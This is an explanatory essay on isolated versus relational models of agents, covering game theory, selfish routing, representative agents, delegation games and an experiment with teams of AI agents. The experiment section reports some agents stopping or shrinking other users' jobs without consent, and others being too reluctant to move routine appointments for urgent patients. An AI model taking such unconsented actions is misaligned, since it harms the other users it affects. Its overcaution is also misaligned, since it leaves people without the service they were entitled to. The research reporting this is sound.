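# Isolated and relational models of agents: when interaction changes the consequences

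## What an isolated-agent model assumes and what a relational model adds

In an isolated-agent model, one agent optimises against an environment that does not react to it, and the analyst counts only that agent's outcome. A relational model represents several agents and the links through which they affect one another. Researchers can often use either model for the same situation, such as a shop setting its prices, a driver picking a route, or a program booking restaurant tables for its user. The isolated version is much easier to solve, but it can be badly wrong about an action's consequences. The theory of when that happens comes from economics, network science and systems science, and much of the recent evidence comes from experiments with groups of AI agents.

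In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. An optimiser is an agent that picks the action with the best expected result by some measure of its own, such as profit or time saved. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects the result. It is fixed if the rule linking actions to results stays the same whatever the agent does. A fixed environment can still be random, as weather is when it varies from year to year in a pattern that doesn't depend on which crop a farmer plants.

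### One decision-maker, then several

The standard mathematical form of a one-agent problem is the Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. His worked example is a slippery corridor with three cells, L, M and R. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R gives a reward of 1, all other transitions give 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of moving right from M is therefore V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), which gives about 0.976. The same reasoning gives 0.857 at L, and the best policy is to go right everywhere. The problem is tractable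 because the probability of a successful step stays at 0.8 however often the agent walks the corridor.

In a game, by contrast, each agent's payoff depends on everyone's actions. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses (the first agent's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
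| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first agent cannot determine its payoff from its own choice alone, since cooperating yields 3 or 0 depending on what the other agent does. It can still look for a best response, meaning the action with the highest payoff against a given action of the other agent. Defecting is the best response to both cooperation (5 rather than 3) and defection (1 rather than 0). The same is true for the second agent, so both defect. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of actions in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Each agent gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

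With more agents, it helps to draw the interaction graph, a network whose nodes are agents and whose links show who directly affects whom. The strength of a link, called coupling, is how strongly one agent's state or action changes another's. The prisoner's dilemma has two nodes and one strong link. An isolated-agent model is equivalent to a graph with no links.

An analyst can sometimes model an agent in isolation without losing anything the agent needs. Garrido-Merchán states the condition for this as a proposition about stochastic games, which extend Markov decision processes by letting the next state and the rewards depend on all the agents' actions together. If all the other agents follow fixed rules, one can average over their actions and include the result in the transition probabilities and rewards. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal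 policy is a best response to the others. Engineers rely on this when they train one agent at a time with single-agent methods. The condition fails whenever the agents learn simultaneously, because the averaged probabilities change while each agent is still estimating them. Even where the condition holds, the proposition concerns only one agent's own reward and leaves out what happens to the others.

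In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) find the same assumptions, mostly unstated, in mainstream AI development. They call these exogeneity (the process that generates the data does not depend on what the agent does), stationarity (conditions in use match conditions in training) and singleton framing (other agents are patterns to predict, with no strategies of their own). Their example is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms follow the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although each system has done well by its own objective. The scenario is invented, so it is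 not evidence that such things happen, but it contains several distinct effects that are worth examining separately.

### Direct effect, spillover and response effect

Suppose an agent changes its action from a to a′ while everyone else is doing b, and suppose the others eventually settle on b′. Write U for the agent's own outcome, V for the sum of everyone else's outcomes, and W = U + V for the total. Then

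W(a′, b′) − W(a, b) = [U(a′, b) − U(a, b)] + [V(a′, b) − V(a, b)] + [W(a′, b′) − W(a′, b)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, the change in the agent's own outcome while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The second is the spillover, which economists call an externality. It is the change in the other agents' outcomes, again with their actions fixed. The third is the response effect, the further change in everyone's outcomes once the others adjust. The equation is an identity because the intermediate terms cancel, so it holds even if no agent is rational and they never reach an equilibrium. An isolated-agent model keeps the first bracket and drops the other two.

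Suppose a firm gains 5 from some change, and three neighbouring firms lose 1 each while they carry on as before. The neighbours' reactions then reduce the group's total by a further 6. The total effect is 5 − 3 − 6 = −4, whereas the isolated model shows a gain of 5.

The same split applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If the first agent defects from mutual cooperation, it gains 2 and the second agent loses 3. The second agent then defects too, which lowers the first agent's payoff from 5 to 1 and raises its own from 0 to 1, so the response effect is −4 + 1 = −3.

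| | Firm with three neighbours | Prisoner's dilemma, from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +5 | +2 |
| Spillover | −3 | −3 |
| Response effect | −6 | −3 |
| **Change in total outcome** | **−4** | **−4** |

In the second column, the agent that moved first bears much of the damage. Its payoff rises from 3 to 5 and then falls to 1, which is 2 less than it started with. Even someone who cares only about that agent therefore needs the response term.

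This arithmetic depends on two choices. The first is to use a plain sum for W. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944) points out that nobody can maximise several people's outcomes at once, because in general those outcomes peak at different points. An analyst therefore has to decide how much each person counts, and a plain sum counts everyone equally. Different weights would change the numbers but not the way they split. The second choice is b′. The response effect has a single value only once the analyst has specified how the others adjust and how long to wait. Trivedi and colleagues stress that many social situations have several equilibria, some much better than others. In those situations, the same initial move can have different response effects depending on where the group ends up.

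The spillovers and responses that an isolated model leaves out can also be benefits. When they are, the model understates the value of an action.

### From one agent to many

The decomposition describes one agent's change. Analysts usually want to know what happens when many agents make the same change, and the quick way to estimate that is to multiply the effect for one agent by the number of agents. Multiplying implicitly adds two more assumptions.

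The first assumption is that effects add up. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent defects from mutual cooperation and the other doesn't, the total outcome falls by 1, from 6 to 5. If effects added up, two defections would lower it by 2, but they lower it by 4, from 6 to 2. An analyst who had measured the spillover perfectly for each agent separately would still predict only half the loss, because each defection does more harm when the other agent also defects.

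The second assumption is that the agents' errors are independent. Suppose 100 agents each fail on a given day with probability 0.1. The expected number of failures is 10 whether or not the failures are related. If the agents fail independently, the count will nearly always be within a few of 10 (the standard deviation is 3). If they all share the same fault, all 100 fail together on about one day in ten, and none fail on the other days. Testing a single agent cannot distinguish these two cases. The usual game-theory formula for expected payoff also assumes independence. Garrido-Merchán remarks that it multiplies the agents' probabilities together only because each agent draws its action separately, which is a fact about how the agents randomise and not about the game.

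These gaps are easy to miss because the isolated model can predict behaviour very well. In the prisoner's dilemma, it correctly predicts that the first agent defects, because defecting gives that agent a higher payoff whatever the second agent does. But it also predicts that the first agent will gain 2 over mutual cooperation, when the agent actually ends up worse off because both defect. Accurate predictions of what agents do are therefore weak evidence that a model is right about the consequences.

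### Crusoe, the atomised actor and the representative individual

The contrast between the two kinds of model is older than AI, and von Neumann and Morgenstern gave it its classic form. Economists of their day, particularly in the Austrian school, often began with Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, dividing his goods among his wants. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that Crusoe controls every variable that affects his satisfaction, except for things like the weather, to which he can assign probabilities. He can then maximise the expected result. His problem may be long and tedious, but it is an ordinary maximisation problem.

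A participant in an exchange economy tries to maximise something that depends partly on variables other people control. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems" and denied that probability could solve it, because the other people are reasoning too. Crusoe, alone on his island, faces "dead" facts, whereas a trader faces prices that depend on other people's plans, which depend partly on what those people expect the trader to do. Adding another participant therefore changes the kind of problem, while giving Crusoe more goods to allocate makes his problem harder only in a technical sense.

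Other agents can be treated as part of a random environment, as Garrido-Merchán's proposition allows, if their rules stay fixed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were writing about people who revise their rules, so their argument doesn't contradict the proposition.

They also saw a possible way back to Crusoe. When participants become very numerous, each one's influence may become negligible, in the way that a gas of some 10²⁵ particles is easier to describe than a solar system of nine bodies. Under free competition people would then face fixed conditions and behave like a crowd of Crusoes. They hoped that this would turn out to be true and complained that economists were treating it as established. Their main worry was coalitions. If participants group themselves into cartels or trade unions, a market with a million people in it may really have a handful of players. (Average-based models of large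 populations are the modern descendant of that hope.)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had set aside imitation, advertising and custom, arguing that such influences may change what a person wants without changing the form of the maximisation. Four decades later the sociologist Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, objected to how both economists and sociologists handled those influences. Standard economics, he argued, works with an "undersocialized" actor. In a perfectly competitive market, a buyer who runs into mistrust or sharp practice moves on to one of countless other sellers, so personal relations matter only as friction. Much sociology had the opposite fault of treating people as obeying norms they absorbed in childhood or from their social class. Granovetter noticed that both accounts leave the actor atomised, because they assume that once an analyst knows the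 actor's preferences or class, the actor's current dealings with particular people make no further difference.

His remedy was to treat economic action as embedded in concrete, ongoing relationships. He also warned that economists who did study relationships tended to take a typical pair, such as a worker and a supervisor, and detach it from its history and from everyone else the two people knew. This atomised the pair instead of the person. The warning applies to any relational model, because including one link in the interaction graph is not much of an improvement if the analyst removes all the links around it.

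Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, attacked the many models of whole economies that replace millions of consumers with a single "representative individual" whose purchases equal everyone's total. These models apply an isolated-agent model to a whole population. Kirman explains their appeal by noting that economists wanted to build their models on maximising individuals and also wanted the economy to have one stable equilibrium. Sonnenschein, Debreu and others had shown that adding up the demands of well-behaved consumers can produce total demand of almost any shape, so maximising individuals alone did not guarantee such an equilibrium. Economists avoided this problem by assuming a single consumer.

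Kirman argues that representative-agent models can fail even on questions in which coordination among individuals plays no part. A policy may affect people differently, so that a representative who matched the total before the change no longer matches it afterwards. He cites a model built to test whether margin requirements would make stock prices less volatile. The requirements bind only some investors, so an analysis based on the original representative is misleading. His most damaging case is a numerical example by Michael Jerison with two consumers and two situations. The representative's choices exactly match the consumers' combined choices, but the representative prefers the first situation and both consumers prefer the second. This can happen because the representative's preferences are fitted to total purchases, which do not show who got what. The model describes total purchases correctly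 but would still recommend a policy that both consumers would reject.

In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) asked when a mixed population has a representative whose preferences belong to the same family as those of its members. They proved that, for private goods, this requires each member's utility to have the form c·x + h(a), where x is what the person consumes and a is whatever makes that person different, such as patience or attitude to risk. So an extra unit of consumption must be worth the same to everybody, rich or poor, and nobody can be averse to risk. The utility functions that economists normally use do not meet this condition. The theorem does not rule out a single-agent model as a rough approximation, but modellers have to justify the approximation in each case.

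### Individuals and the links between them

A relational model does not require holism, the view that groups or social structures explain things that no account of individuals can. Game theory starts from individuals and their choices, and so do agent-based models, which are simulations that give each agent a simple rule and then let the agents interact.

Methodological individualism, the doctrine that social phenomena must be explained through the actions of individuals, leaves more room for relations between people than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces the term to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in 1908 and the doctrine to the sociologist Max Weber. It distinguishes the doctrine from atomism, the position of Thomas Hobbes, who proposed to consider men as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without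 ties to each other. Weber's doctrine requires only that explanations refer to what people do and why, and people's motives can be entirely social.

Examining individual incentives has also prevented mistakes. Some Marxists held that capitalists keep a "reserve army of the unemployed" in order to hold wages down. The philosopher Jon Elster asked what any single capitalist would gain by doing so. A firm that stops hiring while new workers are still profitable bears the whole cost, while the benefit of lower wages goes mostly to its rivals. This spillover became visible only when someone looked at one firm's incentives. Individualists were guarding against the assumption that a group's members will act because the group would benefit, and people who use relational models need to guard against it too.

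Friedrich Hayek's example of a path through the woods shows how much individual choices can explain. One walker picks the easiest way through the undergrowth and flattens it a little. The next walker finds that way slightly easier, takes it, and flattens it more, until there is a path that nobody planned. The account describes only individual choices, but a model of one walker in a fixed wood would not produce the path, because the path forms as each walker changes the undergrowth for the next.

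Hodgson's *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* (2007) notes that "explanation in terms of individuals" can mean individuals alone or, as in a relational model, individuals plus the relations between them. He argues that nobody has ever produced an explanation of the first kind. Even the theory of competitive markets, which looks like the best candidate, assumes that traders can communicate and that property rights exist and are enforced. Game theory takes the rules of the game as given. Hodgson offers his claim as a "folk theorem" without formal proof and says that one counterexample would undermine it. He thinks the second kind of explanation is sound but should not be called methodological individualism, because it gives structure as much weight as individuals.

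Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that explanation should move up to the level of the group when a group-level regularity holds across many different arrangements of the individuals in it. Their example is the hypothesis that democracies do not fight each other. Many different combinations of citizens and institutions make a democracy, so a person-by-person account would miss what the cases have in common. This is a reason to choose the level of description to suit the question, and it does not change the three-term decomposition.

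The same debate has now reached research on AI safety. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has mostly examined one model at a time, which was adequate when a single model answered a single query but is less so now that AI agents read and act on each other's output. They explicitly keep a version of methodological individualism and take Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as a pattern. In Schelling's model, households with only mild preferences about their neighbours sort themselves into sharply divided districts. In a group of AI agents, an engineer sets the links: who can send messages to whom, which outputs are visible and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all together, and what each one remembers. An experimenter can therefore change the links without changing the agents, and see how much of the outcome changes. This is very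 hard to do with firms or households.

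## Costs that fall on others

An agent that optimises correctly for itself takes every action whose direct effect on its own payoff is positive. It will take an action that raises its payoff by 2 and lowers its neighbours' by 3, and it will pass up one that lowers its payoff by 2 and raises theirs by 3. Each choice leaves the combined payoff 1 lower than it could have been, although the agent has calculated its own payoff correctly. Making the agent better at optimising doesn't help, because a more capable agent also finds more harmful actions. Much of the theory of this problem concerns road traffic, where it is easy to calculate how much one driver delays the others.

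### Pigou's two roads

The English economist Arthur Pigou published the standard example in 1920. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) presents it with two roads between the same two places and a very large number of drivers. The first road is long but immune to congestion, and always takes an hour. The second is short but narrow, and takes x hours, where x is the share of the traffic on it.

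The narrow road never costs more than 1, and it costs less whenever anyone is on the long road. Every driver therefore takes the narrow road, so x rises to 1 and each driver's cost in equilibrium is 1.

Now suppose that somebody could assign drivers to roads. With a share x on the narrow road, the average cost is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers pay 1, as before, and the other half pay only 1/2. So the equilibrium wastes a quarter of all travel time, even though there is an arrangement that makes half the drivers better off and nobody worse off.

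Suppose 800 of 1,000 drivers are already on the narrow road. The next driver who switches to it saves about 0.2, but adds 0.001 to the travel time of each of the 800, or 0.8 in total, so the group loses about 0.6. If x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, a switch has a direct effect of 1 − x and a spillover of −x. The total stops improving when half the drivers are on the narrow road, but drivers keep switching until the direct effect reaches zero, at x = 1. The loss is hard for any one driver to see, partly because nobody on the road would notice a delay of 0.001.

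### A free road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found a more surprising case. Two routes lead from a start to a destination. Each has a narrow stretch, where the travel time is x when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, and a wide stretch, where the travel time is always 1. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. Half the traffic takes each route, so every driver's travel time is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2.

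The city then builds a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short and wide that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now take the narrow stretch of the first route, cross over, and finish on the narrow stretch of the second. The first driver to try this has a travel time of 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, which is 1/2 less than before. The other drivers follow, until both narrow stretches carry all the traffic and take 1 each. Everyone's travel time is now 2. Going back to an old route saves no time, because that also takes 1 + 1 = 2.

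A planner who multiplied the first driver's saving by the number of drivers would forecast a gain of 1/2 each, but each driver actually loses 1/2. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) points out that the best possible traffic pattern in this network is the same with or without the link. It also cites evidence of similar behaviour after new roads were built in congested cities.

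They also describe a mechanical version, in which a weight hangs from an arrangement of springs and strings, and cutting one taut string makes the weight rise. Springs have no interests, so the paradox doesn't depend on human selfishness, only on a flow that settles on the easiest available path. The damage can be far worse than in Braess's example when the network is larger and travel times rise more steeply with traffic. Roughgarden shows that in a network with n junctions, removing some roads can cut everyone's travel time by a factor of n/2. He also shows that no efficient algorithm can detect the paradox in general, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt).

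### The price of anarchy

The computer scientists Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any assignment of routes could achieve. It is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 in Pigou's example and 2 ÷ 3/2 = 4/3 in Braess's example with the new link.

Roughgarden and Tardos explained this agreement by proving that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if the cost of every road is linear, meaning it has the form ax + b with a and b not negative. This limit holds for a network of any size, with any number of starting points and destinations, and Pigou's two roads reach it.

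The proof is short enough to sketch. Let f be the traffic on a road in equilibrium, f* the traffic on it in the best pattern, and c(f) its cost. In equilibrium every driver is on a cheapest path. So if costs stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, no rearrangement of the traffic could lower the total, and adding up over all roads gives

Σ c(f) · f ≤ Σ c(f) · f*

The right-hand side evaluates the best pattern using the per-unit costs at equilibrium, which overstates its true cost by Σ a(f − f*) · f*. For a given f, each term in this sum is largest when f* is half of f, where it equals af²/4, and that is at most a quarter of c(f) · f. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most the best cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, so it is at most 4/3 of the best cost.

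The theorem limits how much can go wrong, and therefore how much central control could gain. With linear costs, a planner who controlled every driver could save at most a quarter of the total travel time. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, call the result "a welcome surprise", because economists had known since the nineteenth century that road users do not bear the costs they impose on others. The theorem also limits the harm from Braess's paradox. With an extra road, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total, which is no higher than the total at the old equilibrium. So a new road in a linear network can raise total travel time by at most a third.

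Both of the theorem's assumptions matter. If the narrow road costs x¹⁰ instead of x, its cost stays close to zero until it is nearly full. Everyone still takes it, at a cost of 1 each, but sending about a fifth of the traffic the long way would cut the average cost to 0.28, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. This ratio grows without limit as the exponent grows. Transport engineers often use costs that rise with the fourth power of traffic, for which Roughgarden gives a worst-case ratio of about 2.15. Waiting times in a computer network's queues climb steeply near full capacity, and for these the ratio has no upper limit. For steep costs, Roughgarden and Tardos could still prove a weaker result, that the total cost at equilibrium is never higher than that of the best pattern for twice as much traffic.

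The second assumption is that each user controls a negligible amount of traffic. If users instead control noticeable amounts, equal in size, and each must send all of their traffic along one path, the worst case for linear costs rises from 4/3 to 2.5. The calculation also assumes that traffic reaches an equilibrium, but agents that keep adapting to one another may never reach one.

### Charging for the spillover

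Pigou's remedy was to make people pay for the costs they impose on others. Economists call such a payment a Pigouvian charge. The right amount follows from a result that Roughgarden and Tardos take from earlier work on traffic. A little extra traffic on a road with cost c(x) raises the total, per unit of new traffic, by

c(x) + x · c′(x)

The first term is the cost that the newcomers bear themselves. The second is the spillover, the extra delay c′(x) multiplied by the amount of traffic delayed. If every driver faces both terms, the equilibrium is the best traffic pattern, provided that the total cost on each road, x · c(x), is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as traffic grows.

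On Pigou's narrow road, the spillover at the best pattern is 1/2. With a toll of 1/2, the narrow road costs x + 1/2 and the long road costs 1, so drivers split evenly without anyone assigning them. Drivers can then optimise for themselves, and an isolated model of each driver gives the right total. The same toll on each narrow stretch of Braess's network makes the new link harmless. The old routes and the crossing route all cost 2 including tolls, so nobody gains by leaving the original pattern.

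Drivers may not like the scheme, because time and toll together still add up to 1 for each of Pigou's drivers, as before. The whole gain of 1/4 goes to the toll receipts (half the drivers pay 1/2 each), so drivers are better off only if someone spends the money on their behalf.

To set a fixed toll, the authority also has to know the spillover under the best traffic pattern, which nobody has yet observed. In today's traffic, with everyone on the narrow road, the measured spillover would be 1. A fixed toll of 1 would raise the cost of the narrow road to 1 + x, so drivers would abandon it and the average cost would be 1 again. A toll that varies with traffic avoids this mistake but requires constant measurement. The authority must also be able to identify the road's users, collect the toll from them, and know how drivers trade time against money.

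Where tolls can't be collected, an authority can sometimes get part of their benefit by making certain roads slower. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, this can bring the worst-case ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the optimum below 4/3, even counting the added delays.

### Bargaining over the spillover

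The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could often settle the matter by bargaining among themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first agent gains 2 by defecting and the second loses 3 as a result. If the first agent is free to defect, the second can offer it 2.5 not to, which leaves both 0.5 better off than if the first had defected. If the first agent instead needs the second's permission, it would have to offer at least 3 for something worth 2 to it, so it doesn't ask. The first agent cooperates in both cases, and the initial rights determine only whether the second agent has to pay for that cooperation.

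This works only if both sides know who holds the right, negotiating costs less than the gain at stake (here only 1), and somebody enforces the agreement. Enforcement is difficult in the prisoner's dilemma because each agent would still gain by defecting after the money had changed hands.

Bargaining is also harder when many people are involved. When all 1,000 of Pigou's drivers are on the narrow road, the first one to leave loses almost nothing, since the long road also costs 1. The others together gain about 1, so a very small payment would be enough to persuade that driver to switch. But each of them gains only 0.001 and would prefer that somebody else pay. Bargaining therefore works much better between a factory and its one neighbour than among a city's drivers.

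Software agents could make negotiation take much less time and effort, which is a reason to hope they will do better than drivers, but easier negotiation solves only part of the problem. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments among the things that can prevent both sides from gaining. If only one agent knows how much it would lose by making a concession, it has a reason to exaggerate the loss, and the other side may then walk away from a deal that would have helped them both.

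### Serving each user well does not secure a good joint outcome

Many people now delegate tasks to AI agents that then deal with other people's agents. The usual safety question is whether an agent does what its own user wants. Hammond and colleagues argue that even if every agent does, this will not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalized this argument mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*.

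In a delegation game, each person (the principal) has one agent, and only the agents act. The game has two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents and one for the principals, because an agent may not want quite what its principal wants. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| | Each agent and its own principal | The agents as a group |
|---|---|---|
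| **Alignment** | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another |
| **Capability** | How close the agent comes to its best response, given what the others do | How far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium, towards the highest total |

The four measures are independent. For any game, and any value from 0 to 1, there is another game in which one measure of our choice has that value and the other three are unchanged. Perfect scores throughout the left-hand column are therefore compatible with any scores in the right-hand column.

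The proof that this can be disastrous uses a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, mutual cooperation gives an average of 0.99, and mutual defection gives 0.01. Each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always plays a best response. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, so the principals lose 98% of the range between the worst and best payoffs. Other payoffs can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

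Agents can also incur large losses when they want nearly the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from a list. Both receive roughly the lower price, and the player who named it gets a small bonus at the other's expense. Each player wants to undercut the other by one step, so the only equilibrium is at the bottom of the list. As the list gets longer, the players' preferences become almost identical, but the loss again approaches the whole range.

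A smaller example has two self-driving cars that choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. The first payoff in each cell belongs to the first car or its passenger:

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

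The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it. The cars then get a total of 6 out of a possible 8, and the passengers get 5 out of a possible 10. If the cars learned to cooperate, they would take different roads. Their total would be 8 whichever of them took the beachfront, but the passengers' total would be 10 if the first car took it and 6 if the second did. The cars' payoffs don't favour the arrangement that is better for the passengers, because the first car doesn't share its passenger's liking for the sea. Cooperation between agents and alignment with their users therefore can't replace each other.

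Even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and the agents reach the highest total of their own payoffs, the principals do not necessarily get the highest total of theirs, which Sourbut and colleagues call perhaps counterintuitive. The result is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no principal could gain without another losing, but the agents may weight people's interests differently than an outside observer would. For instance, an agent that expresses its user's mild wish as an urgent demand can tilt the result towards that user without misrepresenting the order of the user's preferences.

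### Experiments with several users' agents

The theory proves that serving users separately can go badly, but not how often it does in practice. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five AI models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Qwen3.8-max. It used 77 scenarios in four environments, each with several users and one scarce resource. Every scenario compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages, while "silent teams" could not. Not every model ran in every environment.

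In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens, the small chunks of text used to measure AI use. In one scenario, their 92 jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her runs for a launch review on Monday, Omar's are routine, and Rosa writes that hers can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically within about 25 minutes, so if an agent does nothing, its user's jobs still leave less of the budget for the other researchers.

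The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best feasible plan. Silent teams scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, communicating teams scored 30% and 12%, and coordinators scored 64% and 32%. Messages helped a great deal here, but they closed less than half of the gap between silent teams and coordinators.

Larger teams did worse, partly because many of their agents never acted. The share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores of larger teams were most strongly associated with spending on jobs that never finished.

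The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Because the group often gained when one user lost, it is awkward to judge conduct by restraint alone or by the total score alone.

The second environment is a merge queue, the line in which software changes wait for automatic tests before they join a shared codebase. Four users each want a change merged before a release deadline, but there isn't enough testing time for all of them. Communicating teams achieved 81% (Opus 5) and 78% (Sonnet 5) of the best plan's value, against 92% and 93% for the coordinators. Teams mostly failed to put the valuable changes first. They merged the more valuable change first in only 19–49% of pairs, against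 97–100% for the coordinators.

In the third environment, urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments. An agent can fit a patient in only by moving somebody's routine appointment, and then it has to rebook the person it moved. A run succeeds for a patient if both parts happen in time. Sometimes each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In other scenarios the facts were scattered over several calls, so that a man on the blood thinner warfarin asked only to move next week's test, while his daughter mentioned to a different agent that he had just started an antibiotic that interacts with it. The percentages below are success rates for communicating teams and coordinators:

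| Model | Facts together: team | Facts together: coordinator | Facts scattered: team | Facts scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

Being able to exchange messages didn't reliably help in the clinic. Opus 5's silent teams did better than its communicating teams (81.0% to 69.5%) on the runs that both completed. Silent agents in the clinic could still leave notes on a patient's record, whereas those in the shared-budget environment were cut off from each other.

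In the fourth environment, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip. One user makes a particular request, such as ordering only cheap side dishes so that the others can eat better, and the measure is whether the final order meets it. Coordinators met the request about twice as often as communicating teams (88% against 44% for Opus 5). The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but often hadn't read it before ordering. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked checkout while messages were unread, 73% of the reruns met the request, compared with 46% without the rule.

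### Why the teams did worse

These results are a poor measure of the value lost to self-interest, a sort of price of anarchy for AI agents, because the teams lost much of their value through inaction, unfinished jobs and unread messages. Pigou's drivers, by contrast, make no mistakes. A toll would do little for an agent that never acts, because tolls work by changing the behaviour of agents that weigh costs and benefits.

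In the clinic, the Opus 5 agents were arguably too reluctant to inconvenience one patient for the sake of another who needed the slot more, and the group did worse as a result. Of the urgent patients they failed to fit in, 75% were booked on a later day because the agents did not move a routine appointment when the facts were together, and 57% when the facts were scattered.

The comparison also changes the information available to each agent, because the coordinator receives every user's request and so starts with information that no team member has. The clinic results give some idea of how much this matters. With the facts together, the gap nearly vanished for GPT-5.6-terra and fell to about 4 points for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, so scattered information explains a large part of the gap for those models. It explains much less for Opus 5, whose gap was 12 points with the facts together and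 14 with them scattered. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's teams missed, an agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get a timely appointment.

The choice of scenarios may also have favoured the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios during development so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%, and did not screen them for teams. The screening was a reasonable way to make sure that a single agent could do the task, but it also selected scenarios that suited a coordinator.

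The strongest evidence against a fixed penalty for separate agents comes from changing their instructions. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the clinic team to look for a routine appointment to move before offering an urgent patient anything else, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Users still had separate agents, but success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the 84.3% and 74.2% their coordinators had reached.

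Something similar happened with the shared budget when teams were given a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better than leaderless teams at every size, and teams of four and eight overtook the coordinator when the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value. In the hardest merge queue scenario, adding a lead without guidance made results worse, lowering Opus 5's team from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents which changes mattered most, without adding a lead, raised that team to 97%, although this figure comes from only five runs. The teams seem to have needed a shared ranking of the work by value more than they needed a lead.

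Paliskara and colleagues did not compare a team and a coordinator given the same instructions, so their results don't show that a well-instructed team is better than a well-instructed coordinator. The clinic coordinator never received the new instructions. The shared-budget coordinator's brief ended with "Do your best for everyone", while every team lead was told to aim for the most good per token and warned against equal shares.

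## Other agents respond

In Braess's network, the new link made trips slower once other drivers followed the first driver onto it. An isolated model often works when other agents react by a fixed rule, but it works much less well when they change their rules.

### Fixed rules and changing rules

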